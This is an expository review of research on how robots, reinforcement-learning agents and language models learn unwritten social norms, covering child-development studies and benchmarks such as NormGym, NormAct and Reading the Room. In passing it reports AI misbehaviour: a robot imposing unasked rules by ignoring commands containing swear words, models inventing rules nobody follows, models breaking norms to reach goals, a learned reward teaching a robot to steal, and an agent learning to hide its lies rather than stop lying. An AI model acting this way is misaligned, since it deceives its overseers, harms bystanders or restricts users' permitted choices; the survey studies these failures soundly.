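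Commentary also requires a child to have some idea of what others expect and to be able to put a rule into words. Heyes thinks children learn this largely through conversation. For example, six-year-olds usually can't work out the moral of a story, but they can when they explain the story to an adult. Other researchers believe people inherit a mental mechanism specifically for norms, since every society has norms and children pick them up early. Heyes replies that societies with similar problems could have developed norms independently, and that children may have plenty of opportunity to learn them.

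If Heyes is right, a learner can learn to comply with a norm without minding when others break it. Heyes cites economic games in which people gave more if they had experienced institutions that punish meanness, but were no more likely to punish other players for giving too little. Köster's agents also learned compliance and enforcement separately.

### Chimpanzees and fruit flies

In *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, Monsó and Moore (2023) object that Heyes leaves it unclear which animals have norms. If compliance and enforcement are enough, many species with quite simple minds would qualify, which they find improbable. If commentary is necessary, the definition excludes every animal without language, regardless of how it behaves.

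Chimpanzees sometimes copy each other in ways that may be a form of compliance. In one group, they copied a high-ranking female who put grass in her ear, and in another they copied the unusual gait of a disabled companion. There is less evidence that chimpanzees enforce norms. They scream when they see aggression against infants, even unrelated ones. But when researchers showed them videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant, they looked for longer than at videos of aggression towards adults and, with one exception, did not seem upset. Females that join a new group take up its way of cracking nuts, but Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) argues in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* that this need not involve a norm, because chimpanzees tend to copy influential group members anyway.

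Monsó and Moore also discuss fruit flies. A female that sees other females mate with males of a certain colour comes to prefer that colour, and the preference can spread until it becomes a local tradition. If a social norm needs reactions that uphold it, this tradition isn't one, because no fly objects to another's choice. The simulated drivers that settled on one side of the road also complied without enforcing anything, whereas Vinitsky's agents both complied and enforced.

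Monsó and Moore also point out that "I do not like your behavior" is a weaker claim than "Your behavior is inappropriate", which appeals to a standard that others share. A frown can mean either, which is a problem for any learner that relies on frowns. If a resident frowns when the care robot moves a chair, the robot can't tell whether it has broken a rule of the home or annoyed someone who liked the chair where it was.

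### Seeing a rule in a single act

Young children, by contrast, sometimes find rules where there are none. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested 48 three-year-olds in each of two experiments. An adult rummaged in a bag, found an object and something to use as a tool, and moved the object in an odd way, such as pulling it towards her with a hooked branch. Nobody said there was a right way to do it. The child then had a turn. Finally, a puppet got the same result by a different method, such as putting the branch on top of the object and pulling.

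Some of the children had the action shown to them by an adult who looked at them and said "Look!". Others saw a stranger at another table do the same thing deliberately without taking any notice of them, or do it by accident and say "Oops!". In the second experiment, the objects were rubbish from a bin bag, such as crumpled paper and a damaged snail shell. Each child did four tasks, and the table shows in how many of the four they protested on average:

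| How the adult acted | Objects from the adult's own bag | Rubbish from a bin bag |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents, but whether the adult was showing them what to do made no significant difference. Even in the condition with the most protest, children objected in only 39% of the tasks. The researchers also counted simply showing the puppet the adult's method as protest, and they excluded six children who had not corrected the puppet's mistakes in a warm-up game.

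Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, found that children treat new actions as having a right and a wrong way, even without being taught or hearing words like "should". Children also enforce rules they have made up themselves. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to invent a way to play with a toy, then had a new puppet play with it differently. Five-year-olds protested about equally often whether they had invented and played the game alone or with others. Three-year-olds also protested, but less often.

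Heyes doubts that three-year-olds in such experiments have a norm in mind when they protest. They have just seen the object move one way, so another way is surprising and unpleasant, and adults have often rewarded them for copying. Familiarity alone cannot easily explain the results in the table, because children protested much less when the adult had made the same movement by accident. But children may have learned that copying deliberate actions pleases adults and copying accidents does not. Heyes suggests testing this by rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If they then protest when the puppet copies the adult, they have probably learned to protest in the same way they learn other things.

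Children also over-imitate, copying actions that serve no purpose along with those that do. This is a quick way to learn a norm whose purpose is hard to see, such as soaking maize, but it leads to mistakes. For an agent like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's, seeing one person walk round the lawn multiplied the odds that a rule existed by about 3.3. To be 95% sure of the rule after seeing one walker, the agent would have to start out 85% sure. If it started out 85% sure of each of its 68 candidate rules, it would expect about 58 of them to be in force before seeing anyone act.

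Older children also confuse what is common with what is right, as a robot does when it takes a custom for a norm. Heyes cites a study in which researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and said things like "that's not allowed".

### What a silent observer can see

Some norms are much easier to learn by watching than others. Queueing is one of the easiest, because it happens in public view many times a day and people often react at once when somebody pushes in. Keeping a suitable distance in a corridor is similar.

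Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms: instructions, what others do, the benefits and drawbacks of those actions, and approval or disapproval. A learner without language can't use instructions, but these are fairly rare anyway. Approval and disapproval can also be scarce, since people don't praise one another for things like standing in line. A place where nearly everyone complies would be ideal for teaching a robot norms, except that there is little disapproval to learn from.

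People also do nothing about many violations. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, described violations to 314 adults in Quebec, such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre, and asked what they would do. On average, they chose to do nothing in 73% of cases, gossip about the person in 12%, make a derogatory remark in 10%, and avoid the person in future in 5%. Only the remark would be obvious on the spot, so an observer would see no clear sanction for about nine violations in ten. At that rate, the agent in the poisonous berry example would keep eating the berry, because it stopped only when others punished it more than 12% of the time. The figures are rough, since 93% of the participants were women, and real onlookers may show disapproval with a look even when they do nothing else.

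Communities also differ in how they show disapproval. The participants next saw how 22 other people had responded to new violations, with 15 of the 22 choosing the same kind of punishment. Afterwards they chose that punishment more often themselves, even for different violations. A robot that had learned to listen for angry voices might miss disapproval in a place where people show it by keeping away.

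A robot would also have to learn norms again in each new setting. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. They asked each person either what people are supposed to do there or what they are not allowed to do, and kept the ten most common answers to each question for each of eight places. Of the 80 things people were supposed to do, 70 came up for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. So prohibitions carry over better between places, but they are harder to learn by watching.

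### Prohibitions, secrets and exceptions

When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. A robot could watch a care home for a month without seeing anyone read a resident's diary, which is forbidden, or juggle in the corridor, which is merely unusual. It could not tell just from not seeing either that only one is forbidden.

In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that no current algorithm could make use of the benefits people forgo. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents now can, as in the lawn example, where the benefit is a short cut that an agent can measure. To recognize that reading a diary is tempting, an agent would have to know something about human curiosity.

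Scheutz and Little take a more cautious approach in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent watches norm-abiding shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If all the shoppers it sees in a given situation do the same thing, it treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats those actions as permitted and all others as forbidden. This lets it practise shopping without breaking any norms, and it can also work out general duties, such as having a basket and paying. However, if every shopper happened to turn left at the entrance, the agent would treat turning left as obligatory. If it had only seen shoppers walk past someone who had fallen over, it would treat helping as forbidden. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action that looks obligatory may simply be the best one available.

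An agent can learn some privacy norms by watching people. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a domestic robot entering a bathroom where someone may be present. A robot could learn to knock first by seeing people knock and seeing the reaction when somebody doesn't. But if it passes on a private conversation, the person concerned may not find out and get angry until months later, and the robot will have trouble connecting the anger with what it did.

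Dishonesty can also go undiscovered for a long time, and an observer often has to understand what somebody said to tell that it was false. If people get angry only about the lies they discover, an agent may learn to avoid their anger by hiding its lies instead of by not lying.

Exceptions to norms are hard to learn because they are rare. Suppose a robot watches 1,000 people arrive at a queue, and ten of them go straight to the front because they feel faint. Nobody objects, which suggests that this is allowed. But people quite often don't object to ordinary queue-jumpers either, so the robot also has to notice what those ten people had in common.

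An agent can learn more easily from conflicts between norms if it already knows the norms. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* presents a method for finding the weights under which an ideal norm-follower would act most like the people the agent has observed. If everyone in a library shouts when a shelf is about to fall on somebody, the duty to warn must outweigh the rule about silence. The demonstration used only a simple grid world, though, and a robot in a real library might go years without observing such a conflict.

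### What a learned reward leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that inverse reinforcement learning is not enough to make a robot act ethically. When people judge an act, they consider the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms that apply, and what else the agent could have done. A reward function does not separate these considerations. Malle and colleagues (2020) noted that it does not distinguish a community's norms from other people's personal preferences.

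Suppose two residents of the care home both leave the television on the news. One likes the news, while the other would rather watch football but thinks it rude to change the channel. A reward of 5 for having the news on would explain both residents' behaviour. But if everyone else left the room, a helpful robot would change the channel only for the resident who prefers football. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents are better placed to tell the two residents apart because they keep shared rules separate from individual wants.

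Arnold and colleagues also show how a robot could learn to steal. A simulated shopper has 50 dollars and wants a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to it. Buying it is worth 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it is worth 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shop catches the thief. If the shop catches fewer than 30% of thieves, stealing has the higher expected value, and a shopper trained by reinforcement learning will steal. A robot that infers its rewards from this shopper will learn to steal too. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns from observation has this problem, but they think a learned reward is especially hard to correct afterwards, for example by talking to the robot.

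Other norms depend on what has happened before. Suppose the robot should visit two residents in turn, returning to the corridor between their rooms after each visit. Its next visit should depend on whom it has just visited. If it registers only that it is in the corridor, it cannot learn to alternate from any reward function, because the same action will always look best there. Arnold and colleagues prove this for an abstract version of the problem, in which such an agent makes the wrong choice half the time.

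Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a simulated care robot. The robot had to help a patient if the patient's latest signal was to go ahead, and leave the patient alone if it was to stop. Each signal came at about one step in ten. After learning a reward function from correct demonstrations, the robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps in each of 500 trials.

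The robot failed because the researchers attached rewards only to situations, so this result is weaker evidence against reward learning than it seems. The robot registered whether it had helped at the previous step, so it could have obeyed the norm by carrying on as before until the next signal. But helping led to the same next situations whatever the patient had just signalled, so the robot could learn only to prefer helping, to prefer not helping, or to be indifferent. Rewards for particular actions in particular situations could have taught it to respond to the signals.

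The robot in the corridor still has a problem because nothing there indicates whom it visited last. A designer could add a record of the last visit, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that someone who knows which parts of the past matter already practically knows the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan added something like this record when they gave their agents a term for how long ago a farmer last paid somebody. Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to have the robot search for a logical formula that fits what it has seen, using terms for time such as "until", though the search is slow for complicated norms. They accept that a neural network with a memory might also learn what to remember, but it would be harder to inspect.

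A robot may also follow a norm without knowing its purpose. A robot that watches people whisper in a library may learn that people should speak softly there, or that they should avoid making any noise. Both rules fit what it has seen, but only the second is a reason not to run its vacuum cleaner. If it has also seen people frown at a ringing phone and a scraping chair, it has some evidence that noise is the problem. So a robot can learn something about a norm's purpose from people's reactions, as long as it sees enough different violations.

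Malle and colleagues concluded in 2019 that observation alone would not produce agents with norm competence. A norm-competent agent should distinguish what is required, forbidden and permitted, recognise which setting it is in, and estimate how many people follow a norm and how strongly they demand it. When norms conflict, it should follow the one people demand more strongly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents meet only part of this standard. They assign the same loss to breaking any prohibition, so they would treat a ban on facing east as seriously as a ban on taking someone else's apples. Malle and colleagues recommend giving a robot an initial set of norms that researchers have identified for its role, and letting it update them from observation, feedback and instruction.

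### Moral rules and local ones

A robot may learn how strongly people object to an act without learning whether they consider it morally wrong or only against a local rule. The children in Turiel's research thought hitting was wrong whatever the local rules. Gonzalez-Cabrera notes that people also tend to judge moral violations more severely than breaches of convention.

Critics doubt that these features always go together. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about an officer who whipped a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, when this was normal and legal. Many thought it was acceptable then, but very few thought it would be acceptable now. So people may judge even a harmful act partly by the rules of its time. Some participants may instead have thought that safety at sea once required such discipline.

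Sanctions are a poor guide to whether a norm is moral or conventional, because a teacher may send a child out of the room for hitting someone or for wearing pyjamas. The severity of the sanction helps a little, but people can be harsh about harmless things, as the Awá are to the man with bright feathers on his arrows. Seeing who gets hurt also helps, since someone usually cries after a blow, while pyjamas upset only the teacher. But a child may also cry at the dentist, where nobody has done anything wrong, and some wrongs, such as tax evasion, have no visible victim.

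Heyes cites research by Shaun Nichols and colleagues suggesting that people could come to treat moral and conventional violations differently through general learning. But the learners in their models start with concepts such as agent, intention and cause, which Köster's agents, for example, did not have.

The robot could also compare communities. If another school lets children wear pyjamas, the rule against them must be local. But a rule the robot finds everywhere may still be a convention, and a serious wrong may be accepted in every community it visits. Turiel and his collaborators could ask children whether hitting would be all right if the principal allowed it. A robot that can't ask would have to find a school where the principal allows hitting and see whether anyone still objects.

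### Unjust and outdated norms

A robot can learn a norm correctly and still do harm by following it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of a robot receptionist in western Europe that asks visitors to remove anything covering their faces, a common expectation in workplaces there. Some Muslim women would have good reason to object. In the example, the company chooses the robot's norms after consulting people, but a robot that learned by watching visitors could make the same mistake. If 97 visitors in 100 take off their sunglasses and scarves, the robot may well conclude that everyone should.

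Enforcement can also be paternalistic. A robot that ignored any command containing a swear word would make its user follow a norm she may not accept, even though her swearing harms nobody.

In what is called pluralistic ignorance, a group may keep up a norm that few of its members want. In an office where everyone stays until seven, most people may privately want to leave at five but believe that the others would disapprove. A robot that watches them sees only that everyone stays, and it could watch for years without discovering the misunderstanding, which an anonymous survey could reveal.

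Norms also go out of date. Suppose a robot has seen 1,000 people break a dress code, 800 of whom met with disapproval, and then people stop caring about the code. If the robot weights all its observations equally, it must see another 600 people break the code without disapproval before its estimate of the chance of disapproval falls from 80% to 50%. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation, as the drivers did when they learned which side to keep to, five people are enough. But it will also be quicker to give up a norm that still matters to people if it meets a few tolerant onlookers.

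If nobody breaks the code, neither way of learning helps the robot at the door detect whether people still care about it. They may be complying partly because the robot objects when they don't.

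## Do language models learn unwritten norms better?

Language models are trained on a vast amount of text about how people behave. In *NormGym*, the three strongest of the seven language models did better than networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, but the four smaller ones did worse than those networks on a familiar floor plan. The best model finished its task without breaking the hidden norm in 55.3% of tests, compared with 8 to 13% for the networks.

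A model can break an unwritten norm because it doesn't know the norm, doesn't notice that the norm applies, or hasn't yet learned a norm that is local. A care robot may know that people knock before entering a bedroom, but not notice that the door in front of it leads to one. It also can't learn from reading that people in this particular home knock twice and wait for a bell. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and language models are much better at some than at others.

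### Knowing familiar norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with 555 people in the United States. The people had rated, from 0 to 9, how appropriate behaviours are in particular situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Language models then predicted the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any single person's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the people, GPT-5 better than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

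The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the people gave their own judgements rather than predicting an average. If half of them rate singing in a park at 6 and the other half at 8, everyone is 1 point away from the average of 7, although nobody has misjudged anything, and a model that answers 7 is exactly right. Even so, the models have clearly learned most of these norms, mainly from text.

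Some of the language models' mistakes are strange. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but people rated it 7.72. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging several models' answers would not remove them.

### Noticing that a norm applies

A model that rates behaviour correctly when asked may still overlook a norm while planning how to reach another goal. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated everyday scenes. The model receives a picture from the agent's point of view and an ordinary goal, such as getting to a place across the road, and writes a list of actions. In every scene, the agent can reach the goal by following or breaking a norm that the instructions don't mention, for instance by using the crosswalk or walking straight across.

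In 1,650 attempts, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. In almost half of the attempts, they broke the norm while reaching the goal. They followed the norm in 43.9% of attempts when the researchers named the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, and in 63.8% when the researchers stated the norm itself.

Zhao and colleagues then tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro:

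| Extra information | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| The kind of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The norm itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Giving Gemini a description of the scene helped almost as much as giving it the norm itself, although the description mentioned no norm and recommended no action. Gemini had evidently already learned most of these norms but had not connected them with what was in the picture. Retrieving general norms from a database of 150,000 made little difference. However, a person wrote the descriptions and had to decide which details were relevant, and those details can hint at the norm. For example, a description saying that a cup on the table belongs to somebody else suggests that ownership matters.

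The models did particularly badly on norms that require an extra job. Without help, they never returned a shared object or washed a dish they had used. When told to, they returned the object in only 50.0% of attempts and washed the dish in only 42.7%. They may have been keeping strictly to their assigned task rather than failing to notice the norm. Telling them to stay out of private rooms raised compliance more, from 0.7% to 71.3%.

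Models failed to recognise the norm in 47.3% of attempts without help and in 12.5% when the norm was stated. But the share of attempts in which they sacrificed the norm to the goal, or the goal to the norm, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

The norms in *NormAct* are familiar. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests local norms that often go against a model's usual manners. The model reads a group chat and writes the next message. In one chat, college friends respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. Nobody states the rule, but the chat contains a few examples of it.

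Claude Fable 5 did best of the eight models, following the local norm in 47.4% of the 38 scenarios. The researchers then added a hint that a repeated local pattern or norm might be relevant, without saying what it was. This raised Fable 5's score to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.8% to 84.2%. So both models could usually work out the norm from the examples, but without the hint they often did not work it out or did not act on it. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse with it.

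These results are rough because each scenario accounts for 2.6 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the answers, including its own. Winiarek and colleagues also left out scenarios in which an earlier Gemini model complied without having seen any examples. This makes the test harder, but it prevents a model from passing just by being polite. The chats contain no sanctions, so they don't show whether the friends would mind some sympathy.

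### Learning a norm from scratch

*NormGym* requires the model to write down its best guess about the norm at every step. This reveals that there is a norm to look for, but the model still has to work out what it is. There are 50 norms of four kinds. Some restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding them to leave through the bottom door. Others restrict how agents may move, for example by allowing them to move only on even-numbered turns. A third group prescribes the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag away from the counter. The rest determine who may use what. For example, agents in orange shirts may sit only at the top left.

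The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café on a grid, with an ordinary task such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Most of the other agents follow the norm, but at least one ignores it and gets sanctioned. The newcomer then takes three tests in the same café and three in a place it has not seen before, such as a library or a bank. It keeps its final guess for these tests but can no longer revise it. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. To succeed, the newcomer has to complete the whole task without any violations.

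The table shows the percentage of successful tests, in the café except for the last column:

| Newcomer | Where to go | How to move | How to queue | Who may use what | All norms | All norms, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
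| Better of two networks trained from scratch | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of tests when Li and colleagues told it the norm, but in only 44.0% when it had to infer the norm. It could usually follow a norm it knew, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm properly. The two best models did nearly as well in new places as in the café, so what they had learned was not tied to one floor plan.

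The networks had a million steps of practice with each norm, compared with only 200 for the language models, but they learned hardly anything except where not to go, and even that mostly failed in a new place. The rewards help explain this. An agent gets 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation and 0.1 for each step. An agent that stands still for all 100 steps of a test therefore loses 10 points. Ignoring collisions and the small penalty for steps spent walking, an agent that reaches both goals scores 20 points minus 20 for each violation, so standing still is better if it would commit more than 1.5 violations on average. A network that hasn't learned the rule about even-numbered turns would be likely to break it on every other move. The networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing else.

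The comparison does not isolate the effect of language. The language models were also much larger, and they received a written explanation of the task, the rewards and the possible actions. They also kept a record of recent steps, while the networks' input went back only one step. Such a short history makes it hard for a network to follow a rule such as visiting a marked zone before sitting down, because its input does not show whether it has already been there. The corridor robot that had to alternate between two residents had the same problem.

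*NormGym* also doesn't show how the models compare with an ordinary person. The 88% success rate for people counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms. Fifty people tried two norms each, an average of four people per norm. Suppose that each person either passes or fails, and passes 41% of the time. All four then fail with a probability of 0.59⁴, or 12%, so the best of the four passes 88% of the time. The published figure is therefore consistent with an average person doing worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues wanted only to check that people could solve the tests.

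The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In *NormGym*, four smaller models succeeded in at most 4% of tests. Scores therefore seem to rise with general ability, so the latest models may well do better than 55%.

### Learning from other agents' mistakes

The models' guesses about the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting sanctioned. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how closely each guess matched the real norm, and human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its scores. Guesses improved most after a model broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally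 on that and their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red X. Every violation in *NormGym* brings this sanction, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the guess. The model revised its guess only after it was sanctioned for a move of its own.

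How the models received the evidence may partly explain this. A red X on another agent appeared in the picture, but the prompt also described the model's own sanctions in words. The model's memory covered only the last ten steps in detail, so it had access to about 30 of the 173 moves at a time. Still, 30 counterexamples should have been enough.

A model that learns mainly from its own violations has to offend people to learn, which Malle and colleagues wanted robots to avoid. It also wastes most of the available evidence, because a newcomer mostly sees people following norms.

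The stronger models also tended to guess too many rules. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more, of which 43% had no basis in the norm and 29% repeated its instructions. When the norm was a queue that bends to the left, the model described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents also inferred rules that nobody followed. Such rules do no harm in a test if the newcomer can still reach its goals, but a care robot that needlessly avoided half the common room would be less useful.

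Training has not solved the problem so far. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. When they trained it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%, but it never succeeded in the full test. Training it both to judge others' moves and to choose its own raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might benefit more from such training.

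### Copying the norm and everything else

In *Reading the Room*, Hadfield and her co-authors have a small language model join two others in debating difficult exam questions. The two established members follow a hidden writing norm, such as including a smiley, using fewer than 30 words, or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the established members share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer therefore learns from text that never states the norm.

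The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more often over 50 questions. It has a reason to learn the norm, because seeing the others' reasoning helps it answer correctly. But with only a record of its last ten debates, its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%, and even a version using Claude Sonnet mostly failed to follow the norms.

The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second language model that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

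- *Direct Edit* makes the message consistent with examples of the members' writing, without stating a rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the rule in words and then applies it.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that got answers with messages that did not.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps track of what each member seems to believe and expect.

The modules helped a lot, though the effect varied with the norm and the model inside the module. With *Infer + Edit*, messages followed the norm about 63% of the time when the module used Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. *Direct Edit* was the most successful design, averaging 61%. Putting the rule into words therefore gave no advantage on average, perhaps because a wrong description causes errors in every message based on it.

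Some norms were hard to follow even for a module that had learned them. Messages included a required tick symbol 79% of the time, but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time when that was the norm. It is hard to keep an exact count while writing an argument. Other differences are harder to explain. With Qwen3 8B, *Direct Edit* began messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. The two rules differ only in the nonsense word, so a model that had learned the rule should do about equally well on both.

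Hadfield's team next gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. For example, if the norm is to include a smiley, one member might also write everything in lower case and the other might use a lot of exclamation marks. Each member gets answers without using the other's habit, so neither habit can be necessary. The newcomers copied the habits anyway, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. Where the norm was to include a lightning symbol, one module correctly identified it but also included a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements, and invented a purpose for each. The modules that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less.

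Such copying is reasonable when it has no drawback. A message with a smiley, no capitals and plenty of exclamation marks gets an answer just as a simpler one does. The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave the members wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. At about eight words a line, a sonnet's fourteen lines use more than half the limit. Although the newcomers and their modules knew about the limit, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half with the best model, Gemma 4 31B. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

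The researchers conclude that language models imitate behaviour without identifying which parts of it the community enforces. The falling scores are indirect evidence for this, since they show that the habits interfered with performance but not how often the newcomers copied them.

A similar test in *NormGym* had a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had always succeeded and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm itself. Under one of the other two norms, which forbade leaving by the bottom door, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

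GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those in the debates, and the researchers had picked norms it could already learn. A red X also refers to a single move. "No response" could be a reaction to anything in a message of up to 200 words, which makes it as hard to interpret as silence from a group of people.

### When researchers supply the norm

An agent that has learned no language can also benefit if someone else works out the norm for it. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some for changing speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision leaves the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people, who could respond to each other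 only by speeding up and slowing down.

Five small, fast language models then took over from one of the players for two seconds at a time. Three increased the estimated risk of a collision without becoming more likely to cross first. The fourth crossed first more often but also increased the risk, and the fifth lowered the risk but crossed first less often.

Yang and colleagues arrived at three principles by comparing good rounds with bad ones. It should become clear early who will go first. If one player presses ahead, the other should give way. The player with the better position or speed should usually have priority.

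To measure how clear the outcome is, they use entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the possible outcomes)

In each round, the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide. If these three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If the pedestrian has a 90% chance of going first and the other two outcomes have 5% each, it is about 0.57 bits. The entropy fell quickly in good rounds but stayed high until late in rounds that ended in a collision.

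For the second principle, the researchers give each player an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. The two angles should add up to about 90°. A much smaller sum means both players are pressing ahead, and a much larger sum means both are holding back.

All five language models coordinated better once their prompts included the principles. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate one of them. When people played with the network based on the improved prompt, each pair earned almost four times as many points as with the one based on the original prompt, and 43% more than two people playing together.

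The researchers also trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The first was rewarded mainly for its own score and for making progress safely. The second also gained reward when the two players' combined prospects improved, and lost reward when the outcome remained unclear for too long or the angles did not add up to 90°. For example, if both players press ahead at 20°, their angles add up to 40°, which is 50° too low, so the second agent loses 0.02 × 50/90, or about 0.011, at that step.

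By the end of training, the estimated risk of a collision was about 5% for the agent with the norm rewards and 15% for the agent without them. In a tournament among ten programs, the agent with the norm rewards scored highest, just ahead of the network based on the improved language model. The agent without the norm rewards also scored fairly well, but largely at its opponents' expense.

Four networks trained to imitate the recorded players did worse than both programs with the principles. The network trained only on the best rounds did worse than the other three, probably because its training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation and task rewards alone cannot recover the norms behind good coordination. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they did not test a combination of practice and human data like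 the one Cornelisse and colleagues used for driving.

Some practice opponents of the agent with the norm rewards had learned from a language model, so the agent wasn't entirely independent of language models. But it needed no text to use the principles, and the language models' training on text gave them no advantage over it in this game. Both got the principles from Yang and colleagues, who had found them in the recordings and supplied them as prompts to the language models and as rewards to the other agent.

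## Is language necessary for value alignment?

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, doubts that people could pass on human values in general through rewards and without words, as Yang and colleagues did with their principles. He argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. If he is right, an agent that learns only from conduct, touch and sanctions may acquire good manners, but people should not rely on it when the stakes are high. He doesn't claim that language is sufficient, since people who share a language often fail to align their values.

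### The mechanic and the car owner

LaCroix treats value alignment as a kind of what economists call a principal-agent problem. In these problems, one party, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act on her behalf, and the agent may not do what she would want. An earlier version of the paper, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), gives the example of a car owner and a mechanic. The owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic may profit from extra ones. In value alignment, the principal is a person and the agent is an AI system.

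He argues that these problems come from unequal information more than from conflicting aims. Suppose an unnecessary repair earns the mechanic 200 dollars. If the owner knows as much about cars as the mechanic and can see all the work, she can insist on a contract that imposes a 201-dollar fine for each unnecessary repair, and the mechanic then has no reason to cheat. If she would catch only one unnecessary repair in four, the fine has to exceed 800 dollars. If no court could establish whether a repair was necessary, she could not enforce any fine.

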